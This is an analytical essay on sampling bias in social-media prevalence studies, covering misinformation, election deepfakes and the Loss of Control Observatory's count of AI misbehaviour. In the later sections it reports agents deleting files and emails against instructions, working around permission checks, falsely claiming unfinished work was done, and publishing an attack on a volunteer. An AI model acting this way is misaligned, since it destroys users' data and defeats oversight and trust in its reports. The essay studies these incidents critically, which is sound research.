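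Some of the widening of the Slovak interval probably has another cause. The researchers had no record of which keyword had found which post on Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn, so they assigned all these posts a single "empty" keyword and resampled it with the others. With 100 keywords on the list, about 37% of draws omit any given keyword, since (1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37. More than a third of draws would therefore exclude all posts from those three platforms, about half the data in each language, and leave only TikTok, X and YouTube. Slovak prevalence ranged from 0.7% on Instagram to 18.8% on TikTok, so a change in the mix of platforms could change the estimate substantially. The interval for TikTok alone avoids this problem, so it is a better guide to how keywords affect the estimate.

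The empty keyword also explains why the intervals for Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn barely moved, since every draw from a list with one entry is the same. This does not show that keywords matter less on those platforms. LinkedIn had supplied random samples, but the team searched Facebook and Instagram by keyword and could not calculate the effect.

### Words that nobody listed

Fact-checkers tested each candidate keyword before listing it. Science Feedback explains that they rejected an ambiguous or misinformation-related keyword if its first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. This rule favors keywords that return misinformation, which is what the project measures, so it presumably raises the estimate. Resampling doesn't correct for this, because it treats the listed keywords as a random selection from all the words the researchers might have used. Every resample draws on the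 same list, so any bias in the list shifts the whole interval.

The bootstrap also cannot account for words missing from the list. A forger's post captioned "She finally admits it" contains no listed keyword, so it is left out of all 250,000 estimates. The interval measures how much the estimate varies with which listed words are used, and the true prevalence may lie outside it.

People who choose keywords from memory miss many relevant ones. King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, for keywords that would pick out tweets about the American health reform known as Obamacare. The median list had eight words. Together the participants produced 149 different words, 66% of which came from only one person. A second task, on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, gave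 similar results, and no two people wrote the same list. The researchers measured the average mood of the tweets that each of the 43 Boston lists found, and it ranged from very negative to fairly positive. They point out that almost all the words on the lists are recognisably related to the subject, and argue that people are much better at recognising a relevant word than at recalling one.

Keyword lists can also bias an estimate by favoring one political side. Di Bona, Fraxanet and colleagues (2024), in *Sampled Datasets Risk Substantial Bias in the Identification of Political Polarization*, compared keyword samples with a complete record of 24 hours of Polish Twitter. They estimated users' ideology from the politicians they retweeted. A broad list of party names, politicians, hashtags and general political terms caught about half the retweets of politicians and came close to the full distribution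 of ideology, though it under-represented one side. When the team split the keywords by the average ideology of the tweets containing them, using either half alone shifted the measured ideology substantially. Some shift was inevitable because the list was split by ideology, so the test is best read as showing how much a careless list can distort the result. Researchers could still make this mistake in practice, because the two political camps used largely separate vocabularies. A study of political deepfakes that relied on the words of one party's supporters would tend to find the fakes that those supporters share or complain about.

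King and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an early attempt to have a computer suggest keywords so that the researcher only has to recognise the relevant ones. The researcher starts with a reference set of posts that are certainly about the subject, for example those tagged #bostonbombings, and a larger search set that may contain more. A program learns to tell the two sets apart. Some posts in the search set are so similar to the reference posts that the program misclassifies them, and these are probably about the same subject in different words. The program lists the words that are more common in these posts than in the rest of the search set, the researcher picks the relevant ones, and the process repeats with the longer list. This could catch a change of vocabulary such as the move from #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong, which few people would have guessed in advance.

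For AI misuse, the result depends heavily on the reference set. Posts tagged "deepfake" would mostly lead to other words people use when discussing deepfakes. Confirmed fakes would be a better starting point, but their captions may read like those of any other political post and contain no distinctive word to find.

An easier check is to remove one keyword at a time and recalculate, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. In the invented example, dropping "remigration" cuts the prevalence from 20% to 10%, which shows that the estimate depends heavily on one word. They also recommend using several related words for each theme, including spelling variants, so that the estimate depends less on any one of them.

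### From 1.3% on LinkedIn to 20.1% on TikTok

The same project produced an estimate for each of six platforms, and it is tempting to read them as a league table. But the team reached the posts by different routes. Science Feedback lists those for the second round of collection, in October 2025:

| Platform | How the team found posts | Which posts could enter |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Random sample from the company | Public posts by members and companies in each country |
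| Facebook | Keyword search in Meta's research library | Larger accounts, such as pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers |
| Instagram | Keyword search in Meta's research library | Accounts with at least 25,000 followers or a verified badge |
| X | Daily keyword search through Apify, a commercial data-collection service | Newest posts that day, with a Czech language filter standing in for Slovak |
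| TikTok | Simulated user searches and TikTok's research interface | Videos from July to October |
| YouTube | Simulated user searches, the recommendations beside the results, and YouTube's research interface | Videos from July to October |

These differences can raise some estimates and lower others. Accounts that repeatedly spread false claims had far smaller followings on average than credible ones (116,000 against 557,000 on Instagram), so a minimum audience requirement probably excludes more of them. Weighting by views reduces this effect because small accounts tend to attract few views. Simulated searches on TikTok return whatever TikTok ranks highly for words like "climate scam", while LinkedIn's sample did not depend on such words.

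The gap between TikTok and LinkedIn, the two extremes, is probably too large to be explained by how the posts were collected. In the first round, the odds that a post was misleading were about 19 times as high on TikTok as on LinkedIn. Selection alone would produce that gap only if misleading TikTok videos were about 19 times as likely as legitimate ones to enter the sample. The order of the platforms in between is much less certain. When the keywords are resampled, the interval for X runs from 5.9% to 14.0%, which includes the estimates for Facebook, YouTube and Instagram.

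Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Science Feedback reports that between the two rounds, prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, while Facebook, X and Instagram stayed broadly stable. TikTok and YouTube were also the two platforms that gave the team access to their research interfaces in time for the second round. Their users may have seen more misinformation, but part of the rise could come from the new source of posts. Science Feedback treats the general agreement between rounds as confirmation that its method is sound. The agreement does show that the results are not random noise, but it can't rule out a bias that both rounds share, such as a keyword list that favours viral misinformation.

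In the second round, the fact-checkers also noted which misleading posts contained AI-generated images or video. These made up 24% of misleading posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. Since 25% of the TikTok posts in the prevalence calculation were misleading, about 6% were both misleading and contained AI-generated images or video. The 24% and the 25% both depend on the keywords. More than half of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok was about health, so a list with fewer health words might have produced a noticeably different figure.

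### AI images in two elections

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) compared platforms over the same six days, 24 to 29 April 2025. On X, the researchers collected posts with keywords such as "carney", "poilievre" and "#cdnpoli". They used similar queries on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, and a set of discussion forums on Reddit. They kept only posts with images, and dropped retweets and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. A detection program then flagged the images that appeared to be AI-generated. The researchers call all of these deepfakes, including obvious memes, so they use the term much more broadly than the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues does.

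| Platform | Posts with images | Flagged as deepfakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 9,516 | 7.9% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 48 | 3.3% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 1,441 | 2.2% |

A prevalence estimate from X alone would have been more than three times the estimate from Bluesky alone. The combined figure is 5.9% mainly because X supplied nearly two thirds of the posts.

The choice of platform also affects comparisons within the sample. Overall, the study found that right-leaning accounts shared deepfakes in 9.2% of their image posts and left-leaning accounts in 3.9%, a ratio of 2.4. But most of the right-leaning posts came from X, where deepfakes were common, and most of the left-leaning ones came from Bluesky, where they were rare. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%, a ratio of 1.5. On Bluesky, they were 1.7% and 2.0%, so the right-leaning share was slightly lower. Much of the overall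 gap therefore comes from combining two platforms with different users.

The detector adds an error that also varies by platform. In a test on images from the same collection, it caught 77.9% of 163 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of 1,057 real images. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that their figures are too low because the detector misses some fakes, which is probably right for X. But on Bluesky, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would mean that about 500 of the 1,441 flagged images were real, roughly twice the number of fakes the detector would have missed. This calculation is rough because the rate rests on only eight or nine mistakes, but the true gap between X and Bluesky may be wider than the table shows.

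Counting views instead of posts changes the estimate more than any of this. Deepfakes made up 7.9% of the image posts on X but drew 0.5% of the views, and those that the team classed as politically harmful drew 0.1%. If the percentages refer to the same set of posts, the average deepfake had about one seventeenth of the audience of the average other post. This seems to contradict Chrysidis and colleagues, who found AI-generated images over-represented among the most viral posts with Community Notes. But the samples differ, because posts receive notes when they mislead people, while about half of the Canadian deepfakes were harmless or nonpolitical. Even in Canada, realistic fabricated images attracted more views than most of the political categories. The Canadian study excluded video, so it doesn't cover clips like the minister's invented announcement.

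An American study, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (2025), produced a higher figure for X. The paper, an early version of *Synthetic Politics*, used tweets that other researchers had collected using keywords about the 2024 presidential election. Chen, Ye and colleagues classified 12.3% of the images from July to September 2024 as AI-generated, compared with 1.4% of the texts. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a one-word answer on whether each image was AI-generated.

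The model gave a valid answer for about 90.5% of 2.5 million images. The researchers excluded the rest, which the model either could not download or declined to answer about, probably because the content was sensitive. AI-generated images would make up 11.2% of the whole collection if none of the excluded images were AI-generated, and 20.7% if all of them were. The true share is unlikely to be near the upper end, but the images the model declined to answer about may well be the kind that are most important to count in a study of harm.

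Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 AI-generated images from an art forum, an image generator's website and a set of fake profile pictures, together with 1,200 ordinary images from a public dataset. It scored 0.96 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. AI-generated images made up half of the test set but a minority of the election images. If the F1 score reflects a 4% error rate on both kinds of image, about 3.6 of the 12.3 percentage points would be false alarms. Fakes that the detector missed would partly offset these, making the true share about 9%. The error rate could also be quite different on the screenshots, edited photographs and campaign graphics that are common in election posts.

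The estimates of 12.3% in 2024 and 7.9% in 2025 are not directly comparable, because the two teams searched for different words about different elections, the Canadian team removed small accounts, and one team counted images while the other counted posts. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that AI images on X became less common, or that Canadians post fewer of them. The teams also used different detectors, and the corrections above bring both estimates to roughly 9%. That match is partly luck, since the American error rate is only assumed, but it shows that the detectors alone could account for the whole difference.

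### Search ranking and repeated results

Most of these researchers relied on a platform's own search, which ranks the results and rarely returns everything that matches. AI Forensics examined these rankings in June 2025 for its audit *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*. Using new accounts with internet connections in Spain, Germany and Poland, it searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in English and local languages and reviewed the top 30 results of each search. The hashtags named ordinary subjects, such as #health and #history, which avoids inflating prevalence the way AI keywords do.

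Two people judged each post without seeing its caption or labels. On TikTok, AI-generated imagery appeared in 183 of 720 results on 16 June and 161 of 690 on 26 June, or about a quarter each time. On Instagram it appeared in 19 of 690, under 3%. AI Forensics suggests that TikTok's short videos and its promotion of unknown accounts may suit AI content better. It also suggests that the two companies may rank search results differently. A search-based study cannot separate how much AI content a platform has from how highly the platform ranks it.

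The overall figure for TikTok was stable, but the figures for individual subjects swung widely. Under the political hashtags (#trump and #zelensky), the AI share in Germany fell from 24% to 10% in ten days, while in Poland it rose from 9% to 28%. With so few results for each subject, chance and a handful of viral videos can change the share considerably. Translation also affects the estimate. AI imagery made up more than a third of the results about the pope in Poland but only about 5% in Spain, where the hashtag #papa also returned videos about fatherhood.

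AI Forensics chose the hashtags partly because AI images on those subjects, such as the fake photograph of Pope Francis in a designer coat, had already gone viral or caused controversy. The figure of one in four is therefore likely to be too high for TikTok searches in general, and is probably even further from AI's share of all TikTok videos. Of 140 distinct AI videos the team traced, 121 came from accounts that mass-produce such content with partly or fully automated tools, in the hope that some will spread.

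On average, 31% of the TikTok results and 37% of the Instagram results were duplicates, because the same post can rank under several hashtags or in several countries. The AI shares include these repeats, which is reasonable for describing what people see when they search, since a video that ranks in three countries reaches searchers in all three. But including repeats overcounts distinct posts. The 19 AI results on Instagram, for example, were only 13 different posts. Repeats also affect the margin of error. If the average duplicate rate applies to the top 30, the 720 TikTok results contained about 500 different videos, so a margin of error based on 720 would be too narrow.

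Even the choice of collection software can change the sample. For *WhichTok?* (2026), researchers collected TikTok data for a month with TikTok's official research interface, a free software package and Apify. With the same settings, the tools returned very different datasets, whether the search was by hashtag, keyword or user. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) cites earlier findings that YouTube's keyword search behaves inconsistently and makes random samples very difficult to obtain. Two teams could therefore use the same keywords, platform and definition of harm and still report different prevalences.

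Researchers encountered this problem earlier on Twitter. The company used to offer a free stream containing a sample of tweets and sold access to the complete feed, known as the Firehose, so researchers could check the sample against it. Di Bona and colleagues report that Morstatter and colleagues compared the two and found too many tweets from the United States and Europe in the free stream. Its hundred most popular hashtags had a correlation of only about 50% with those in the full feed.

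### What researchers can obtain in 2026

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest platforms. The misinformation project used the Act's provision on public posts to ask all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, which would have made keywords unnecessary. Science Feedback reports that only LinkedIn supplied one. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements, and as of February 2026 had not replied to an appeal. TikTok and YouTube opened their research interfaces, but neither interface can produce a random sample, so researchers have to search by keyword or filter by date.

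Official access does not guarantee complete data either. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that the interface failed to return some of TikTok's own videos, almost 10,000 advertisements, and videos from at least 1% of creators, with no explanation in the error messages. A 1% gap would hardly matter if it were random, but nobody can tell whether it is without knowing why those creators are missing. Some researchers pay for data instead. Livernoche and colleagues subscribed to X's professional service, but they still got only posts that matched their keywords.

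Under a separate provision of the law, researchers need a national regulator's approval to access internal data, such as records that the public cannot see. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data that day and was rejected in February 2026, as it recounts in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other reasons, the regulator was not satisfied that the applicants had proved that they were researchers or that they were independent of commercial interests. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported on 20 May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and that none had yet obtained access. Officials had met the platforms the day before to help get the first requests under way, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for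 vetted researchers* (2026).

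## From posts to incidents and trends: the Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory keeps a running count of AI misbehaviour reported on X, which it finds by keyword search. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The method comes from *Scheming in the wild*, a study by Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs. They looked for posts in which people shared evidence of an AI system deceiving them or acting against their wishes, and counted 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first.

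As with other failures, users usually know which product was involved, so AI keywords should work much better here than they do for deepfakes.

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intends. Its count is broader because it includes anything "scheming-related", which requires only covertness or a differing goal. For example, it counts an incident when an agent openly deletes files its user told it to leave alone. In other cases, agents worked around permission checks or claimed to have finished work they had not done. The harm was mostly minor or reversible, though some users appear to have lost data permanently.

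### What the search could reach

A post had to meet three conditions at once:

AI term AND (misbehaviour term OR reaction term) AND (image OR link to a shared chat)

| Condition | Examples | Posts it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| AI term | "ai", "llm", "claude", "chatgpt" | Posts that name the system only inside a screenshot |
| Misbehaviour or reaction term | "lie", "bypass", "without permission", "yikes", a skull emoji | Calm accounts in words that are not on the list, and most posts in other languages |
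| Image or chat link | A screenshot of a coding session, a public ChatGPT link | Accounts in text alone, however accurate |

The AI terms are broad, since "ai" by itself is enough, but the published list omits some products. Neither "Kimi" nor "Kiro" is a search term, though both products appear in the study's cases, so a post about either had to include a more general word to be collected.

The search uses more than 1,000 misbehaviour keywords, most of them variations on 175 base terms. They range from technical phrases such as "reward hacking" to everyday words such as "problem" and "plan". But "Claude wiped my project folder overnight" contains none of the base terms, so the search would probably miss it unless the writer added an expression of alarm. The listed words are all English. A post in Japanese could still enter the sample if it combined a product name with a skull emoji, but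 presumably few do.

Other terms bring in many irrelevant posts. "Agentic" is on both the AI list and the misbehaviour list, so an advertisement containing that word and any picture would match. "Deepfake" and "scam", also on the misbehaviour list, bring in posts about human misuse that the later stages have to remove.

Requiring an image or a link gives the researchers something to judge besides the user's word. It also excludes people whose employers forbid them to share screenshots, and it favours misbehaviour that leaves a readable trace, such as an agent admitting in the chat that it ignored an instruction. Successful deception, which would worry safety researchers most, has an inclusion probability close to zero because users don't post screenshots of what they haven't noticed.

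The choice of X narrows the sampling frame further. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose it partly because many professional users of AI and people interested in AI safety post there. They acknowledge that the choice probably over-represents coding agents and under-represents consumer chatbots and systems in healthcare, education and government.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
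|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.49% |
| Distinct incidents after deduplication | 698 | 78% |

A cheap, fast language model screened the posts and was instructed to keep borderline ones. The 183,420 posts that passed are therefore only possible reports, although the study's abstract calls them "transcripts", which makes them sound more certain than they are.

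Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model made by Anthropic, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 based on its text and images. A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and misbehaviour is a more plausible explanation than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when unsure.

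The threshold of 5 is defensible, but the total depends heavily on it. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

Deduplication mattered mainly because 112 of the 895 accepted posts were about one event, in which an agent deleted a user's emails. Without merging, that event would have made up an eighth of the count. The team first used a program to group posts with similar summaries, which produced 809 clusters. It then merged clusters that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar, which left 690. Finally, the team inspected every group of three or more posts, splitting some and merging others, and arrived at 698. The study describes this last step as manual but lists Claude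 Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

Some errors remain. The inspection split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although the study describes two as reports of the same database deletion, two as reports of the same wiped codebase, and the fifth as a round-up of failures by several agents. Counting these as two incidents would lower the total of 698 by three, which hardly matters. The deletion also appears to be one that the press covered in July 2025, three months before the collection window opened. This dating problem could matter more, because the study's trend is based on post dates, so an old event retold in December counts as a December incident.

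### The scorer's unknown error rate

To choose a scorer, the researchers selected 52 posts. Some showed the behaviours they were looking for, and others matched the search but showed nothing relevant. Two experts scored every post, and the team used the average as the consensus. When the experts' scores differed by more than two points, they discussed the post. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each.

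The measure of agreement was a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus, the best result of the nine. The model was also consistent from one run to the next.

A consensus averages out some of each expert's quirks, so it is easier to match than another expert's scores. Picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also inflates the winner's score. The results therefore don't show that the model judges these posts better than a person does. A more serious limitation is that kappa measures agreement across the whole scale, while the incident count depends on one boundary. If the model gives a post 5 when the experts gave it 4, the penalty is only 1/81 of the largest possible one, but a rejected post is counted as an incident.

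The test also cannot show the scorer's false-positive rate on the full stream, which is the share of irrelevant posts it accepts. Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant and the scorer had rejected every one, the true rate could still have been as high as 5.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Many of the 52 were in fact relevant, so the test provides even less evidence about how the scorer handles irrelevant posts.

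With 183,420 posts to score, a very small rate is enough to matter. If none of them showed genuine misbehaviour, a false-positive rate of 0.49% would by itself yield the 895 acceptances. This calculation is a sensitivity test, not a finding. It gives no reason to think that the incidents are false, and some plainly are not. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The volunteer wrote about it publicly, and the agent's owner released the instructions it had been running on. The calculation only shows how accurate the scorer has to be before the total means much:

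| False-positive rate | False acceptances | Genuine posts among the 895 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 92 | 803 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 183 | 712 | 80% |
| 0.25% | 459 | 436 | 49% |
| 0.49% | 895 | 0 | 0% |

The rate cannot be above 0.49%, because the scorer would then have accepted more posts than it did. The scorer was certainly strict, but genuine cases are so rare that even a strict scorer can have low precision.

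The monthly figures narrow the range further if the false-positive rate stayed constant. In the first month, 31,159 posts passed screening and led to 65 incidents, or about 0.2%. A constant rate much above 0.2% would have produced more than 65 false incidents that month. At 0.2%, roughly 380 of the 895 acceptances would be false, leaving more than half genuine. But the rate may not have been constant. For example, long logs from AI agents may give the scorer more to misread than short chats do, and they may have become more common over the period.

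The study could also have undercounted incidents by just as much. It reports no test of the screening model, which discarded 3.2 million posts. If one in a thousand of those posts contained a real case, screening lost about 3,200 reports, more than three times as many as the scorer accepted. Some of these would have described incidents that other posts also covered, but the count could still be far too low.

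People could check the precision with fairly little work by scoring a random 200 of the 895 accepted posts without seeing the model's scores. If they accepted 160 of them, precision would be 80%, give or take five points. A standard formula could then correct the count for the errors. Estimating how many cases the pipeline missed would take far more work, because genuine cases are probably very rare among the rejected posts.

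None of this would catch a convincing fake screenshot, since a human reader may be fooled as easily as the model. The researchers told the scorer to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible stories, but accept that some fakes may have got through. They suggest contacting the original poster when a case needs firmer evidence, and prioritising public chat links, which they say users cannot doctor.

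### Four reasons for a count to rise

Incidents rose from 65 in the first 32-day period to 319 in the last, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain the increase. The researchers compared each day of the first period with each day of the last, and the later day had more incidents in nearly all of the 1,024 pairs (test statistic 1,017). A rough 95% interval for the increase, allowing for incidents clustering on particular days, is 3.4-fold to 7-fold.

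Most of the growth came at the end. The daily average was 2.0 incidents in the first month, 3.6 over the next 88 days (314 incidents), and 10.0 in the final month.

A significance test cannot explain why the number rose. If false acceptances and missed duplicates are small enough to ignore, the count is the product of four factors:

incidents counted = use × rate per use × share posted × share found and accepted

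Use is the number of sessions people run with AI systems. The rate per use is the average number of incidents per session. The share posted is the fraction of those incidents that people post on X, and the last factor is the fraction of posted incidents that the search finds and the scorer accepts. The factors multiply, so changes in them multiply too. If use doubled during the period, people became one and a half times as likely to post, and the last factor stayed the same, the rate per use rose by a factor of 4.9 ÷ (2 × 1.5), or only about 1.6.

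The next table shows how much the rate would have changed under several invented assumptions.

| Change in use | Change in share posted | Change in share found and accepted | Implied change in rate per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | × 4.9 |
| × 2 | None | None | × 2.5 |
| × 2 | × 1.5 | None | × 1.6 |
| × 2 | × 1.5 | × 1.6 | × 1.0 |
| × 4 | × 1.5 | None | × 0.8 |

All five rows produce the same 4.9-fold rise in the count. In the last one, AI systems became better behaved.

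Use of AI agents very probably grew during the five months. The study lists agentic models and tools that companies released in that period, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, and new coding models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The technology firm Tech Jacks Solutions argues that the fivefold rise closely tracks businesses' adoption of AI agents, and that the underlying rate may have been fairly stable. That is plausible, but testing it would require figures for agent use over the same months. The number of accounts would not be enough, because one person can leave several agents running overnight.

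Even a real increase in the rate per use need not mean that any model became more inclined to misbehave. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* notes that its author often gives agents long, difficult tasks with little supervision, which probably makes misbehaviour both more common and more visible. As more people work this way, the average rate rises. For example, an AI system might misbehave in one of every 100,000 short chats and one of every 1,000 long agent runs. If agent runs grow from 5% to 15% of all sessions, incidents per million sessions rise from about 60 to about 160, even though the rate for each kind of session stays the same.

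False acceptances affect the trend as well as the total. With a constant false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month would be false, and about 53 of the 319 in the last. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold rather than about fivefold. A constant error rate would therefore hide part of the rise, although one that grew over time could create the appearance of a rise.

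### What the two baselines rule out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues knew that people might simply be posting more about AI, so they compared the incidents with two other series from X.

| Series | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with an AI term and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

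If X had simply become busier or started returning more results for every search, or if people had become more willing to complain about AI in general, all three series should have grown by similar factors. Incidents grew much more than both baselines, so none of these explanations can account for the whole increase.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month. With both baselines in the model, the remaining growth was roughly 27% a month, so the volume of discussion could account for a fair part of the increase but not all of it.

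The baselines are much less informative about agent use. Most people who complain about AI are presumably not running agents, so complaints could grow slowly while agent sessions multiplied. *Scheming in the wild* acknowledges this, listing wider deployment, heavier use and changes in reporting as possible causes alongside a greater tendency to scheme.

Posting habits could also have changed in a way that the baselines miss. Someone complaining that an agent had lied might have attached a joke picture in October but the full log in February. Both posts could pass screening, but only the one with the log is likely to score 5. The share of screened posts that led to an incident rose from 0.21% to 0.61%, and either more misbehaviour or better screenshots would have that effect.

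Publicity is another possible cause. The 112 posts about the deleted emails appeared over 17 days near the end of the period. Deduplication reduced them to one incident, but it could not remove any effect the story had on readers. Some may have checked what their own agents had been doing, or decided that a similar experience was worth posting, and each of those posts would report a separate, genuine incident.

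The baselines may also correct too much. If agents really do misbehave more often, more people complain, and both baselines rise. Dividing by them then removes part of the change that the researchers want to measure. The nearly threefold increase in incidents per screened post is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rise in the rate per use.

Screenshots of agents doing their job properly would be a closer comparison. Their number should rise with agent use and with the habit of posting logs, but not with misbehaviour. If it had also increased fivefold, the case for a rising rate of misbehaviour would be weak. This baseline would be imperfect too, because people may have different motives for sharing successes and failures, but it would address the two explanations that the existing baselines leave open.

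### When the team collected the posts

Because users delete posts and X suspends accounts, a search in February misses some posts from the previous October but finds nearly all of those from the previous week. Collecting everything at the end would therefore undercount posts from the early months.

*Scheming in the wild* does not state whether the team collected posts as they appeared, but the evidence suggests that it gathered at least the earliest ones later. The search terms include "openclaw", the name of a product that the study dates to November 2025, a month after the window opened. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) puts the start of monitoring in November, while the Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (Sina, 2026) dates the Observatory itself to February 2026. The two accounts conflict unless monitoring began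 before the project had its name, but both dates fall after the window opened on 12 October.

Deletions probably had a modest effect on the measured increase. If 20% of the relevant posts from the first month and 5% of those from the last had been deleted before collection, correcting for the losses would lower the increase from 4.9-fold to 4.1-fold. About 80% of the first month's posts would have had to vanish for deletions to explain the entire rise, which is hard to believe. Deletions would also have reduced the baselines, so their effect should largely cancel out in the comparison with screened posts, unless people delete evidence of misbehaviour more readily than other posts.

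The search terms would also find a larger share of relevant posts from later months. A list finished in early 2026 contains the product names and slang of that time, and may miss words that people used in October and then dropped. If the team instead collected posts live and added terms as new products appeared, the search became wider over time. Readers could judge how much this matters if the team published the date of each search and of each change to the list.

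### The researchers' replies and their critics

Shaffer Shane and colleagues anticipate many of these objections. They first reply that the incidents prove that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, a claim that requires no denominator. This is the best-supported use of the data. It depends on the quality of the individual cases, so the team is right to examine the high-scoring incidents more closely.

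They also argue that the real number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the count. That is very likely true, but under-reporting makes the trend less reliable, because the smaller the share of incidents people post, the more that share can grow. If people post one incident in a thousand, and a burst of publicity raises this to two in a thousand, the count doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same, and 99.8% of them remain unreported.

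Their third argument is that a sudden spike can justify an investigation even if nobody knows its cause. They compare the method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators cannot verify every report, but they can use unusual clusters to decide where to look. The comparison is fair, and it implies that the count is only a reason to look for better data. The researchers accept much of this, writing that their method cannot determine how likely models are to scheme or reliably track changes in that likelihood. Elsewhere, however, they suggest that the data can indicate rises and falls in prevalence, which is true only if inclusion probabilities stay roughly constant.

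Some critics object more to the study's interpretation than to its sampling. A column on the technology site Sify argues that "No AI is scheming, cheating or lying" and that the companies that build these systems deserve the scrutiny instead. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that the study does not establish how many incidents were genuine deception and how many came from poorly specified instructions. Clearer instructions might fix the second problem but not the first. The researchers call telling scheming from malfunction perhaps their most fundamental difficulty. They told the scorer to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which helps, but a screenshot rarely shows why a system did something.

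The scorer rated misalignment and covertness separately for every post, so the team could publish the number of incidents that showed both. That number would be closer to the study's definition of scheming than the figure of 698 is, and readers could see whether it rose as quickly as that figure did.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which generated great excitement but failed because of researcher bias and a lack of rigour. It urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes. *Scheming in the wild* cites the paper as a reason to collect evidence from ordinary use, where no experimenter has set up the situation. This answers the complaint that laboratory tests are contrived, but does less to reduce the reliance on anecdotes. Scoring hundreds of stories by one set of rules is better than choosing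 a few memorable ones, but users still decided which stories to tell, and nobody recorded the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### The fall and rise of 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published new figures on 28 August 2026. According to Sina, the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. News reports describe the last figure as the total for 2026, but Sina's text gives only the end date, so it may include incidents from late 2025.

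The daily averages put the summer in context:

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) emphasised that the number of incidents had almost doubled in a month. This is correct, but June was a low point. The new record was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, so most of the increase between June and July made up for the earlier fall.

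The 47% monthly growth that the study measured over the winter did not continue. If it had, the Observatory would have recorded about 70 incidents a day by late July. The study did not forecast continued growth, and a five-month trend is a poor basis for a forecast. Still, anyone who read the fivefold rise as steadily worsening behaviour would have expected far more than 11 a day.

The count halved between March and June. AI systems may have become better behaved and then worse again, perhaps as companies replaced one model with another. It seems at least as likely that fewer people posted about their agents after the publicity of late winter. The news reports do not describe the method behind the summer figures, so the Observatory may also have changed its search or scoring. A fall in the count can be decomposed in the same way as a rise, and without data on use and posting, the count is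 consistent with all of these explanations.

The researchers also report that a growing proportion of incidents show more serious deception or conflict with what users want. This proportion is somewhat more reliable than the total number of incidents, because a general increase in use or posting raises both the serious count and the total, and so cancels out. It can still mislead if people become more selective about what they post. Once minor failures are familiar, users may report only the shocking ones, which would make the average incident look worse even if agents behaved as before.

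The News International included the researchers' warning that posts on X give only a partial picture. The OECD's monitor logged the July count itself as an event, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

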